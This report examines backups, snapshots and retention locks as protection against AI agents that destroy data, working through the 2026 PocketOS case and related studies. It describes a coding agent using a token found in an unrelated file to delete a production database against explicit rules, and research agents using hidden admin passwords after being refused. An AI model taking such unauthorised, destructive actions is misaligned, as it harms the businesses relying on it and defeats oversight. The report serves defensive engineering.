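# Backups, Snapshots and Version Control as Protection Against Damage Done by AI Agents

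## What restore points do and how a protection layer is judged

Backups, snapshots and version control save earlier states of data, called restore points, so that people can go back to them when something goes wrong. Engineers built these tools to recover from disk failures, break-ins and mistakes at the keyboard, long before AI agents had access to databases. Now the tools also have to protect against agents that delete or corrupt things nobody meant them to touch. A restore point doesn't stop an agent from deleting data, but it can make the deletion less harmful. How much less depends on details that a small example can show.

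Suppose a company sells goods online and keeps its customer records in one database table. At 15:00 an agent that is clearing out test data deletes that table. The last backup, a copy kept apart from the original so that it survives if the original is lost, was made at 02:00 and is stored with a different provider. An engineer notices the damage at 15:20, loads the backup, checks it, and has the shop working again at 18:00. The table is back to its state at 02:00, which is the recovery point. Thirteen hours of writes (new accounts, changed addresses, closed accounts) are gone unless the company can rebuild them from other records, such as its payment provider's. The recovery time, measured from the damage until the service works again, is three hours. The two measures are largely independent, so a restore that takes only minutes can still lose a week of data.

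Other restore points would have reduced the loss. A snapshot records the state of a disk, volume or database at one moment, and one from 14:30 would have limited the loss to half an hour of writes. Many systems store snapshots alongside the original, though, so an agent that can issue commands may be able to delete both. Point-in-time recovery rebuilds the database by starting from a base copy and replaying a log of every later change up to a chosen moment, here 14:59. Soft delete only marks the table as deleted and keeps it for a set period, say seven days, during which the engineer can remove the mark.

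Version control would have helped less. Software such as git keeps a history of the changes that people or programs commit to files. That history probably includes the shop's source code, and perhaps the script that creates an empty customer table, but not the customer records. The checkpoints that coding agents save automatically while they work have much the same limit, because they usually cover only a project's files. An immutable backup is one that nobody can alter or delete before a set date.

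In this report, an AI agent is a language model that acts through other software. The model writes a command or an API call (a structured request to another program or an online service), a surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next one. The agent's reach is limited by its credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that a service checks before carrying out a request. An operator supplies some of them for the task. The agent may find others, for example in a configuration file, and a service that receives a valid token will normally carry out the request however the sender obtained it. An agent can therefore damage anything its credentials give it access to, including restore points if those credentials allow deleting them, whereas a disk failure destroys only the data on that disk.

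### Layer of protection analysis

The chemical industry uses a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which safeguards to count. A plant usually has several, such as the design of the process, the control system, alarms and the operators who answer them, relief valves, dikes and blast walls. According to *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the textbook of the American industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), people sometimes settled how many were enough by emotional appeal, or by giving in to whoever was loudest or most persistent. Several companies developed LOPA in the 1990s to replace that. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes it as a simplified risk assessment with rigid rules, meant to estimate the risk of a single scenario to within an order of magnitude. Bridges and Dowell were also principal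 authors of the CCPS textbook.

In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, a scenario pairs one consequence with one cause, called the initiating event. A petrol tank that overflows because its level gauge sticks is one scenario. A tank that overflows because an operator sent the delivery to the wrong tank is another, even though the consequence is the same. The distinction matters because an alarm that takes its reading from the stuck gauge is useless in the first scenario but may work perfectly well in the second. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, from the consultancy Primatech, states the general principle that the same safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another.

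The claim "we have backups" is too vague to judge, but someone can check whether the nightly backup protects the customer table against deletion by an agent that holds the database administrator's token.

For each scenario, the analyst lists the safeguards and asks which of them are independent protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines such a layer as a device, system or action that can keep the scenario from reaching its undesired consequence, and that neither the initiating event nor another layer can impair. Primatech gives three minimum criteria. The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it protects against the consequence when it functions as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of any layer the analyst has already counted. It must also be auditable, so that people can confirm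 periodically, with records, that it still works.

A safeguard must meet all three criteria to receive any credit, however much it cost. If it does, it receives a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. What that probability might be for a backup is a separate question.

CCPS also has a longer list of seven attributes, and two of the additions suit backups unusually well. Access security means protecting the safeguard itself against unintended or unauthorised changes, which Primatech takes to include cyber attacks. Management of change means somebody reviews and approves a modification before it takes effect. A company may have isolated its backups properly two years ago but undone that last month, when a developer widened a token's permissions to get a script working.

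### Prevention and mitigation

A relief valve prevents a pressure vessel from bursting by opening at a set pressure and letting the contents escape. A dike (or bund, in British usage) is a wall around a storage tank that contains liquid after it overflows but doesn't prevent the overflow. Engineers often draw this difference as a bow-tie diagram, as in AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, with causes on the left, the loss event at the knot, and consequences on the right. Preventive barriers like the relief valve go to the left of the knot, and mitigating barriers like the dike go to the right.

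In a bow-tie diagram of an agent working on a database, the deletion is the knot. Narrow permissions and a rule that a person must approve destructive commands belong on the left, because they help prevent the deletion. Restore points belong on the right, because they help undo it. Soft delete is a borderline case, since a table that is only marked as deleted has arguably not been deleted yet.

Layer of protection analysis is poorly suited to the right-hand side because it makes the simplifying assumption that a layer that works eliminates the consequence. *Incorporating Consequence Mitigation into LOPA* (2020), a conference paper, explains that a mitigating safeguard leaves two consequences to assess, a larger one if it fails and a smaller one if it succeeds, and that analysts tend either to ignore such safeguards or to credit them as if they were preventive. In the shop's case, the larger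 consequence is the loss of its customer records. The smaller one is a three-hour outage and a thirteen-hour gap in the records, which a shop can tolerate. In a hospital's medication records, the gap might be more dangerous than the outage, because the restored table looks complete.

The harm that remains after a safeguard works can also differ in kind from the harm it prevented. The Petro Solutions' *Preventive IPLs vs. Mitigation IPLs*, an article on a trade site, gives two examples: a relief valve that saves the vessel may release toxic gas, and a spill contained by a dike may evaporate and catch fire. Each outcome needs its own analysis, which practitioners do not always carry out. In AIChE's *LOPC Survey*, which concerns losses of containment, 34 of 77 respondents said they do not treat a relief device's discharge as the start of a scenario, while 31 said they do, either always or when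 nothing contains or treats the release.

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 shows how wrong an estimate of the smaller consequence can be. A petrol tank overfilled. Bridges and colleagues argue that, before the accident, most analysts would have expected the petrol to run down the side of the tank and collect in the bund, a wall built to catch spilled liquid, and would have assumed a pool fire at worst. The petrol did collect in the bund, but explosions followed, then a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days, at a cost of around £1 billion. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* explains what such an estimate would have missed. Petrol falling from the top of a tank breaks into fine droplets and vaporises, and a bund does little to contain vapour.

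### Four questions for a restore point

Applying the three criteria to backups gives three questions that anyone can ask about a particular incident. The problem with mitigation adds a fourth.

A copy helps only if it covers the kind of damage that was done. Bridges and colleagues give a dike no credit when the flammable liquid escapes above its boiling point, because much of it will leave as vapour. Likewise, a backup can be sound and still not cover the damage. The backup of a database does not contain the files that an agent removed from a separate file store, and a git history does not contain work that nobody committed. Slow corruption is worse because it can get into every copy. If an agent has been writing wrong addresses into the customer table for ten days and the company keeps seven nightly backups, all seven contain wrong addresses.

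Coverage therefore includes noticing the damage in time. In *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, Chambers (2016), an engineer at the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, holds that a complete layer must "detect – think – do" and complains that claims about operators often cover only the detecting. With backups, detection is probably more often the missing step. The company can restore its data but has made no arrangement for finding out that it should.

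One test of a backup is whether the cause of the damage could also destroy the copy. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one fault both does the harm and disables the safeguard, or disables several safeguards together. Primatech gives the example of an operator's error where the only safeguard is an action by the same operator. Chambers, who helped to assess the studies that British fuel depots submitted after the Buncefield explosion, reports that the regulator refused to credit operators as a safeguard if they relied on the control system's own sensor, worked through equipment belonging to another layer, or had other demands on their time. The regulator did not need evidence that any of these had caused a failure.

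In a cloud account, the shared part is usually a credential, a storage volume, or a setting that deletes the snapshots when someone deletes the database. Under this rule, nightly, weekly and monthly backups count as one layer if a single administrator's token can delete them all. An agent that does the work and also controls the restore is one layer too. Bridges and colleagues describe organisations that counted one safety system as two, although both halves ran through the same controller, and so calculated a failure probability lower than the real one.

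The word "could" matters in this question. If a copy survived only because the agent happened not to delete it, the company was lucky, and the copy's survival did not make its safeguard any more independent. Where layers share parts, Bridges and colleagues rule out the simplified method and tell analysts to use fault trees or event trees, which trace how one failure leads to another. This suggests that the chemical engineers' questions can be applied to AI agents with more confidence than their calculations.

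A restore point should be judged partly by whether anyone has shown that a restore from it works. Industrial plants have a similar problem with the block valves that maintenance crews close to work on a relief valve. Bridges and colleagues report that when several companies compared figures, the relief valve itself failed on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 demands. The chance that somebody had left a block valve closed, even one tagged as sealed open, was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 25. A closed block valve prevents even a working relief valve from relieving pressure, so they count the whole flow path as the protection layer.

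Restoring from a backup requires the decryption key, a compatible version of the database software, enough free disk space, and a person with both the permissions and the instructions. The way to test these is to restore the backup and check that the result is complete and usable; a message that last night's backup completed doesn't confirm any of them. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to a layer that a site has not maintained and validated, and they put a site's own bad test results above any handbook value. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014) describes a laxer practice, in which analysts settle effectiveness and independence during the analysis but often leave auditability until someone has the job of auditing the layer, if anyone ever does. If backup testing is put off in the same way, the first test is likely to come when the shop is already down.

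Even after a successful restore, the company in the example has lost thirteen hours of writes and three hours of trade, and has to piece accounts together from payment records. A better restore point reduces the lost writes but may do little about the lost trade or the labour of rebuilding accounts. The agent may also have caused external effects, which are consequences outside any system that the company can restore. If its clean-up also sent every customer a notice that their account had closed, the restore to 02:00 leaves those messages in their inboxes. The company can then only take a compensating action, such as sending everyone a correction.

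## PocketOS, April 2026: one API call deletes a database and its visible backups

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database and its recent backups with one request. PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept those backups on the same storage as the database, unlike the shop in the example, which kept its nightly backup with a different provider. The main source is a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, dated 25 April.

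PocketOS hosted its database with Railway, a company that rents servers and storage to software developers. The data sat on a volume, which is a virtual disk. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to delete a Railway volume to fix the problem, though nobody had asked for a deletion. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent used the token to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the ID of the production database's volume. The token was valid and the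 API had no confirmation step, so the request deleted the volume, which Crane says took nine seconds.

Crane writes that Cursor's system prompt and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited destructive commands unless someone had requested them. When he asked the agent for its reasons, it admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The press widely quoted this as a confession. It is weak evidence of what led to the API call, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards and on demand, but a wrong guess about staging would fit the facts.

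The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, since Crane's post, written on a Saturday, places it "yesterday afternoon". Some reports, such as ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* (2026), give the 25th, the date of the post.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. By then or soon afterward, PocketOS had loaded a three-month-old backup, which got the firms working again but had none of the reservations or new accounts from those three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendar entries, confirmation emails and records from the payment company Stripe. Stripe was still billing PocketOS's newest customers, although the restored database had no accounts for them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

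It is not entirely clear how long the outage lasted. The "30 hours" in many reports comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. The service was already running again on the old backup when he wrote that.

### Two accounts of the backups

Crane said the backups were missing because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself. Railway's documentation contained a warning that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He argued that such a copy should be called a snapshot, not a backup. The three-month-old copy survived, so it cannot have been one of that volume's own backups, but Crane does not explain where it came from.

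On 27 April, two days after the post, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then published its own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which describes two kinds of backup. Customers can schedule the first kind, and these appear in Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their services. Railway makes the second kind, which it calls disaster backups, whether or not the customer has set anything up. It keeps them offsite for use after hardware failures, natural disasters or the loss of a data centre. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, which automatically removes whatever depends on the deleted item, and this made the backups "look unavailable" in the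 dashboard. Railway recovered the database, Abdelwahab writes, and the customer had all its data again.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Crane described what a customer could see and use on 25 April, when the newest usable copy was three months old, while Abdelwahab described what Railway turned out to hold. Abdelwahab never states outright which copy Railway restored from or how old it was, and "look unavailable" could mean that the scheduled backups still existed even though the dashboard didn't show them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) assumes that Railway used its own backups. A periodic backup would normally miss the last few hours of writes, so "all their data" is a strong claim, and it comes from the company with the most interest in making it. However, Crane confirmed the recovery himself, although he had harshly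 attacked Railway two days earlier.

Reporters writing before 27 April could not have known any of this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described months of data as wiped out, and Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, wrote of a "permanent loss" of the months since the old backup. Railway's statement has superseded both, but some later sources still repeat the original account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a paper from August, says that the backups could not be recovered after a nine-second deletion that spring. In November, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still listed "significant data loss".

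The best available evidence suggests that little or no data was permanently lost. The harm was a weekend of disruption, the manual rebuilding, and presumably some further work to merge the bookings that customers had re-entered with the ones Railway restored.

### An undo window on one route only

Railway already had a safeguard against this mistake. When a person deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway did a soft delete, which meant it queued the volume for deletion, kept it for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The same deletion through the API took effect at once. A forum thread from about a year earlier, in which a customer named ddsna was waiting for the 48 hours to run out, shows that the window already existed then.

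Another Railway customer lost a volume the same way eleven days before PocketOS did. On 13 April 2026, antjanlaban was trying to fix a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place, and deleted the wrong one with `volumeDelete` (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer asked Railway for any copy of the data from before 20:40 that evening, even a block-level snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. A Railway employee, who did not mention disaster backups, replied that a deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

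A Railway representative explained the difference in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum. Dashboard deletions went through a path with a grace period, while the API exposed another operation that deleted the volume without one. Abdelwahab calls the endpoint a legacy one and partly defends its behaviour, on the grounds that automated deployment scripts depend on an API that immediately does what an authenticated request specifies. Delaying only dashboard deletions was reasonable for years, because people worked by hand in the dashboard and called the API from scripts that somebody had written and presumably tested. An agent composes a new request each time, so it can make the kind of mistake a person makes by hand, but through an API operation with no grace period.

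Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that volumes deleted through the API are now also soft-deleted for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays the deletion of backups too, and that it will review the page where customers create tokens.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to a workspace or to a single project and environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope because the process of creating it did not make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped the agent. But Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that one made for managing domains could do nothing else, and the project tokens Abdelwahab describes do not seem to offer that.

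### How far soft delete protects

Would the new rule have saved PocketOS the weekend? Very likely. Crane knew about the deletion almost immediately and had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. With a 48-hour window he could have used the link in the email and had the volume back that afternoon, with no lost writes. In *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026), a thread about a production volume deleted by accident on 5 May, Railway's support bot simply pointed the customer to the link. (The customer didn't mention which route the deletion had taken.)

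The protection depends on somebody noticing in time and knowing what to do. A window that opens on a Friday afternoon closes on Sunday afternoon, so a database that a company uses only for its month-end accounts could be gone for good before anyone missed it. In July 2026 a customer noticed but still lost data, though it was only development data. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes how the customer tried to reattach the volume with Railway's command-line tool, which reported success although the volume stayed frozen and unreadable. Only the emailed link could restore the volume, and it went to the workspace's administrators.

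The API's reply is also confusing. *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer's account, says the API reported the deletion as successful without mentioning the 48 hours, while the volume stayed on the list. The customer needed five attempts to work out what was going on. An agent might well conclude that the command had failed and look for another way to delete the data. The customer also found that a volume not attached to any service did not appear in the dashboard, so a person could not see or cancel its pending deletion there.

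Soft delete also has a drawback that creates pressure to weaken it. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not set up a service again because the deleted volume still counted towards the resource limit. The customer found no button to force the deletion and asked for a way to do it. If Railway added a force option to the API, any token able to delete a volume could probably use it too, and the grace period would then protect only against agents that did not force the deletion.

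### Listing what can delete a copy

The PocketOS incident shows how to test whether the cause of the damage could also destroy the copies. For each copy, someone lists every credential that allows its deletion, every command or API path that deletes it, and every automatic process that removes it, then marks the ones an agent could reach. A copy with any marked item doesn't count as a separate layer of protection against an agent deleting the database.

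Three mistakes are easy to make here, and PocketOS would probably have made all of them. The first is to list only the credentials that people gave the agent. Nobody gave this agent the domain token, which was in a file it could read. The list has to include every key on the machine where the agent runs, and any further keys those give access to. The second mistake is to judge a token by its intended purpose rather than by what it permits. The third is to assume that a safeguard on one route also covers the others. A test of the 48-hour window in the dashboard would have shown it working, so PocketOS also needed to try deleting a scratch volume through the API.

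Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents use a credential that nobody gave them. They ran four small language models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, as agents on database tasks with restricted permissions, and hid an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, but they had seen it in only about 106, so they used it in nearly a quarter of the trials where they saw it. They mostly did so after the database had refused a command, which resembles the situation of the PocketOS agent, stuck on a credential mismatch. The rate varied a lot between models, from 20 of 70 for one to 4 of 34 for another, and the researchers counted the trials in which the agents saw the password only after seeing their first results. The rate can't be transferred to a much larger commercial model, but it does suggest asking whether an agent can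 see a key, since an analyst can't assume that the agent will leave it alone.

Cascades are the hardest part of the list because the command that triggers one doesn't name the backups. The agent at PocketOS issued no command about backups. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which uses the case to work out how insurers might reconstruct such losses, finds two failures: the agent could reach a token with broad permissions, and Railway kept the database and its backups where one deletion removed both. Correcting either failure would have saved the recent backups.

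Agents also delete copies directly. When Kaya and colleagues ran the same experiments with each database's default permissions, 392 trials ended in a permanent loss of protected rows. In 215 of them, the agent had destroyed only a backup table stored next to the original. Most of those agents had been told to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. The other 61 had been told to free disk space, and an old copy of a large table is the obvious thing to delete.

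Applied to the copies a Railway customer might have, the test gives something like this:

| Copy | What can delete it | Could an agent with PocketOS's token reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled volume backups | Deletion of the volume; deletion of a single backup through the API; expiry | Yes |
| Database dumps in a storage bucket in the same Railway account | The bucket's keys; deletion of the project or bucket; a clean-up script | Probably |
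| Database dumps with another provider | That provider's keys; a clean-up script | Only if it can find the keys |
| Railway's disaster backups | Railway's own staff and systems; expiry at an unpublished age | Apparently not |

Several entries in the first row come from Railway's documentation. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists a command to delete an individual backup and another to lock a backup against expiry, which is not the same as locking it against deletion. According to Railway's *Backups* page, daily backups are kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. In November 2026, the page still carried the warning about wiping a volume, with no mention of whether the new delay covers a wipe. Restoring a backup may also remove newer ones. Railway writes in its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* that it does, but on the *Backups* page that the newer backups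 stay on the old volume. Until a customer has tested this, it is safer to assume that they are removed.

The second and third rows concern dumps, which are exports of a database's contents to a file. Railway recommends them as the only copies that survive a project's deletion, and the guide includes a program that makes and uploads one every night. But the worked example stores them in a bucket in the customer's own Railway project. Abdelwahab explains that an account-wide token gives access to everything in the account, so an agent like the one at PocketOS could probably delete the dumps as well as the volume backups. Sending the dumps to another company helps, though perhaps less than it seems, because the upload program still runs at Railway and its settings contain the other company's keys. If those keys allow deletion, the agent could still delete the dumps, though it would need more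 steps. Keys that can only add files would prevent this, and so would immutable backups.

### Counting on a copy the customer cannot see

Railway's copy passes the test of independence rather well, since it survived even though the agent had a token for everything in the customer's account. Kaya and colleagues compare PocketOS with two other incidents and observe that in all three, a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data. A company hosted at Railway might therefore count Railway's copy as its last line of defence.

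PocketOS could not have counted Railway's copy as a backup because Crane did not know it existed. The case for counting it is stronger now that its existence is known, but still weak, because customers can't inspect the copy, test a restore from it or find out how old it is. For more than a day, Railway itself could not tell Crane whether the copy would be of any use.

Railway hasn't promised it either. Months after the incident, its guide to Postgres backups still said that if customers delete a project or volume, only their own offsite dumps survive. That warning is a safer basis for planning than what happened in April. Railway built the disaster backups for its own failures and has been selective about using them for its customers' mistakes. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same help after a command inside the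 database destroyed its contents, and Railway refused because the volume itself was intact. In September another customer, pernorrgren, asked in *Volume data loss* whether Railway had any copy that the dashboard did not show.

antjanlaban's case is the most troubling comparison. It involved the same API command eleven days earlier, and if Abdelwahab is right that Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, there should have been a copy. Perhaps there was none for that volume, or it was useless, or the employee who answered did not know to look. Crane's post, unlike antjanlaban's, was all over the internet within a day. Nothing published shows that the publicity made the difference, but a safeguard that might depend on publicity is not one that a small company can put in its plans.

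A copy that Railway holds does not protect against losing access to Railway. On 20 May, less than a month after the PocketOS incident, Google Cloud took Railway offline by blocking its account. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer mentions this outage in republishing its 2024 article *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*. The article describes a fund with $124 billion that would have lost everything it stored with Google if it had not kept a backup with a third party. Google's copies in other regions did not help, because the deletion reached them too.

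So customers can't count on the copy before an accident. Railway could change that by committing in writing to which kinds of deletion the copy covers, how old it can be, how long it is kept after the original is deleted and how quickly staff will restore it, and by letting customers try a restore. Crane asked for part of this when he called for published recovery times. The 48-hour window is already a better candidate for protection customers can count on, since any of them can delete a test volume and restore it.

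If PocketOS had stored a nightly dump elsewhere, with keys that the agent could not find, Crane could have started restoring it on Friday afternoon, without waiting for Railway to find out what it still had. The dump's one disadvantage compared with Railway's copy is that restoring from it could have lost up to a day of bookings.

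## Backup vaults that an administrator's credentials cannot empty

A nightly dump stored with another provider would have helped PocketOS only if the agent did not find that provider's keys. A retention lock stops even someone who holds the keys from changing or deleting a backup, although an administrator can lift some of these locks.

### Locks that lift and locks that do not

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers retention locks in two services. The simpler lock is Object Lock, which protects individual files in the S3 storage service. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example uploads a dump of its customer table at 02:00 on 1 March and asks for 30 days of protection. S3 records 02:00 on 31 March as the retain-until date. Before then, any request to permanently delete that version of the file fails with an "access denied" error.

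AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that the lock covers only that version. Anyone with write access can upload another file under the same name, which S3 stores as a newer version. If a delete request doesn't name a version, S3 reports success and adds a marker that makes the file look deleted. An agent could therefore report that it had deleted the backup when the locked version was still there. A restore script that fetches only the newest version will miss the locked one.

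Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a particular permission can delete a locked file before its retention period ends by adding a bypass instruction to the request. Amazon's web console adds this instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission may not notice the lock. In compliance mode, users can extend the retention period, but nobody can shorten it or delete the file early, including the root user, which otherwise has unrestricted rights over the account.

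An agent holding an administrator's token probably also has the bypass permission, so governance mode should not be counted as protection against it. Governance mode may still stop an agent with a narrower role, and AWS suggests using it to test retention settings before making them permanent. A legal hold, which protects a file indefinitely, has the same weakness because any user with the right permission can remove it.

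The other service, AWS Backup, keeps copies of databases, disks and other resources in vaults, and its Vault Lock has the same two modes. Compliance mode begins with a grace time of at least three days, when the customer can still remove the lock. After that, according to AWS, neither the root user nor AWS itself can delete a backup before its retention period ends. But the customer can set a grace time of up to 36,500 days, about a century, and the vault's description shows `"Locked": true` from the first day, even though one command can still remove the lock. The `LockDate` field gives the end of the grace time, so anyone checking a compliance lock needs to read it.

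Snowflake, which sells a cloud data platform, also claims in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) that no user, role or agent, not even the account administrator, can delete its write-once backups. Snowflake published the post 18 days after the PocketOS deletion to promote the product, so a customer should try deleting a test backup before relying on the claim.

### What an administrator can still do

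A compliance lock prevents backups from being deleted early, but it doesn't ensure that new ones are taken. If an agent tidying up scheduled jobs disables the shop's backup on the morning of 1 March, each existing copy still expires on its own date, and by 31 March none are left.

An agent could get the same result less visibly by editing the schedule. AWS Backup rejects new backups whose retention period falls outside the vault's limits, so changing the period from 30 days to 5 in a vault with a seven-day minimum makes every later backup fail. An alarm on the age of the newest copy would catch both problems, provided it runs where the agent cannot switch it off.

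In S3, new copies can also get weaker protection than old ones. A retention date set on an individual upload overrides the default for its bucket (S3's name for a container of files), so a machine with permission to set these dates could upload every backup with one day of protection. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period in the bucket's policy.

A locked backup also becomes unreadable if someone destroys the customer-managed key that encrypts it. AWS waits at least a week before destroying such a key, which gives people a chance to cancel, but Vault Lock does not forbid the destruction. Google's equivalent is stricter. According to Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock*, customers cannot destroy a key that encrypts files in a locked bucket until those files' retention periods end. An AWS customer can reduce the risk by putting the key in a separate account, an arrangement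 that AWS describes for its more isolated vaults.

Finally, an administrator may be able to close the account. AWS suspends a closed account for 90 days with its backups intact, then deletes the contents of the vault despite the lock. Ninety days is plenty of time to notice that the production account has closed, but the closure of a separate backup account that nobody logs into is more likely to be missed unless it triggers an alert. Google blocks the deletion of any project (its unit for grouping cloud resources) that contains a locked bucket, but a project owner can remove the block.

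### Four places to keep the copy

Suppose an agent has full administrator credentials for the production account and whatever keys it can find there. How much it could destroy depends on where the copy is and whether it has a lock:

| Copy | What the agent could destroy | What protects the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in the production account | The database and the snapshot | Nothing |
| Unlocked copy in a second account | The database, and the copy if production has deletion rights there | Separate credentials |
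| Compliance-locked copy in a second account | The database, and future copies if it can stop the schedule | The lock until the copy expires, as long as the key and the account survive |
| Unlocked copy with a second provider | The database, and the copy if the agent finds that provider's keys | Separate credentials and a separate company |

The second account is not fully separate if one management account controls both accounts. AWS warns that an intruder with root access to the backup account or the management account can make backups inaccessible, even though the vault still holds them.

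A lock protects a backup from someone with valid credentials, and keeping the locked copy with a second provider also protects against losing the account or the provider. If a small company can manage only one of the arrangements in the table, the locked copy in a second account is probably the better choice against an agent, because keys tend to accumulate on working machines and the lock still holds after the agent finds one.

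AWS sells a ready-made version of that arrangement. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that is always in compliance mode, keeps backups for at least seven days, and stores them in an account that belongs to AWS, not the customer. In the sample output, the lock takes effect when the vault is created, so there seems to be no grace time to undo it. AWS also manages the encryption key by default.

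### Pulling copies out of production

Many companies push copies from the production machine to the backup store, as the dump program that Railway recommends does, so the production machine has to hold a key to the store. That key often allows deletion, because the same program deletes old dumps.

In a pull arrangement, a backup service outside production logs in with a read-only credential and copies the data out. Production machines don't store credentials for the backup store, so an agent searching them won't find any. The agent could still block the service's login or corrupt the data before the next copy. It could not alter or delete existing copies, unless the service keeps only a mirror of production and repeats its deletions.

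The drawback of pull backups is that the backup service can read everything, so a break-in there would expose all the company's data. A company that has to push its backups can get much of the same protection from an add-only key and a compliance lock on the store. AWS Backup is closer to pull, since Amazon's service makes the copies and the production server needs no key to the vault. However, an administrator of the production account can often change the backup schedule.

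### Approval by several people

Most access controls let one authorized person act alone. AWS argues that a single administrator, or someone with stolen credentials, could get around them. An agent with an administrator's token could do the same. If a deletion needs approval from two people who log in with their own accounts, the agent's token is not enough. A company could, for example, require two approvals before anyone gets permission to bypass a governance lock.

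AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a team that approves access to a vault for recovery, not deletions. The company sets up a second organisation, separate from its main one, and appoints approvers there. If the company loses control of its main account, someone in a recovery account asks for access to the vault, and AWS emails the approvers. Once enough of them agree, the recovery account gets a view of the vault from which it can restore backups but not delete them. An administrator of the main account cannot detach the team without the team's own approval.

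This approval process allows recovery even when an intruder or an agent has closed the account or locked everyone out of it. But the recovery time includes the time it takes to reach enough approvers, which could be longer on a weekend.

### UniSuper, May 2024

The accidental deletion at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, shows which copies survive when a provider's own systems delete data. No AI agent was involved.

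Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud to early 2023, when Google's operators set it up with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. The system defaulted to a one-year term and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google sent no warning because it notified customers only of deletions they had requested. Railway's 48-hour window had a similar gap. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, even though usable backups existed.

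The two accounts differ on where those backups were. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said that the deletion reached both geographies in which it had duplicates, and that backups with another provider had minimised data loss. Google later said that the private cloud spanned two zones and that the deletion affected one region. According to Google, backups in its own storage service in the same region survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery, along with third-party backup software.

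Both may be true, particularly if the outside company's software stored some backups at Google. But The Pragmatic Engineer claimed that without a third-party backup, UniSuper would have lost everything it stored with Google, and that now looks too strong. Google has an interest in saying that its storage held up, though UniSuper's website now refers readers to Google's account for clarification.

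The incident is therefore better evidence for keeping copies where the same deletion cannot reach them than for using a second company. The deletion removed the duplicates too, but it did not touch the service that held the surviving backups at Google.

### What ransomware victims' backups were worth

The police have data on ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, but no comparable body of cases exists for AI agents. Ransomware attackers look for backups and delete them, because a victim who can restore has less reason to pay. *Ransomware Economics* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues) studied attacks that companies reported to the Dutch police or took to an incident response firm between 2019 and 2022. Of the victims whose backups were fully recoverable, 11% paid (13 of 122), compared with 28% of those with partly recoverable backups,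 27% of those with no backups, and 58% of those whose backups turned out to be unrecoverable.

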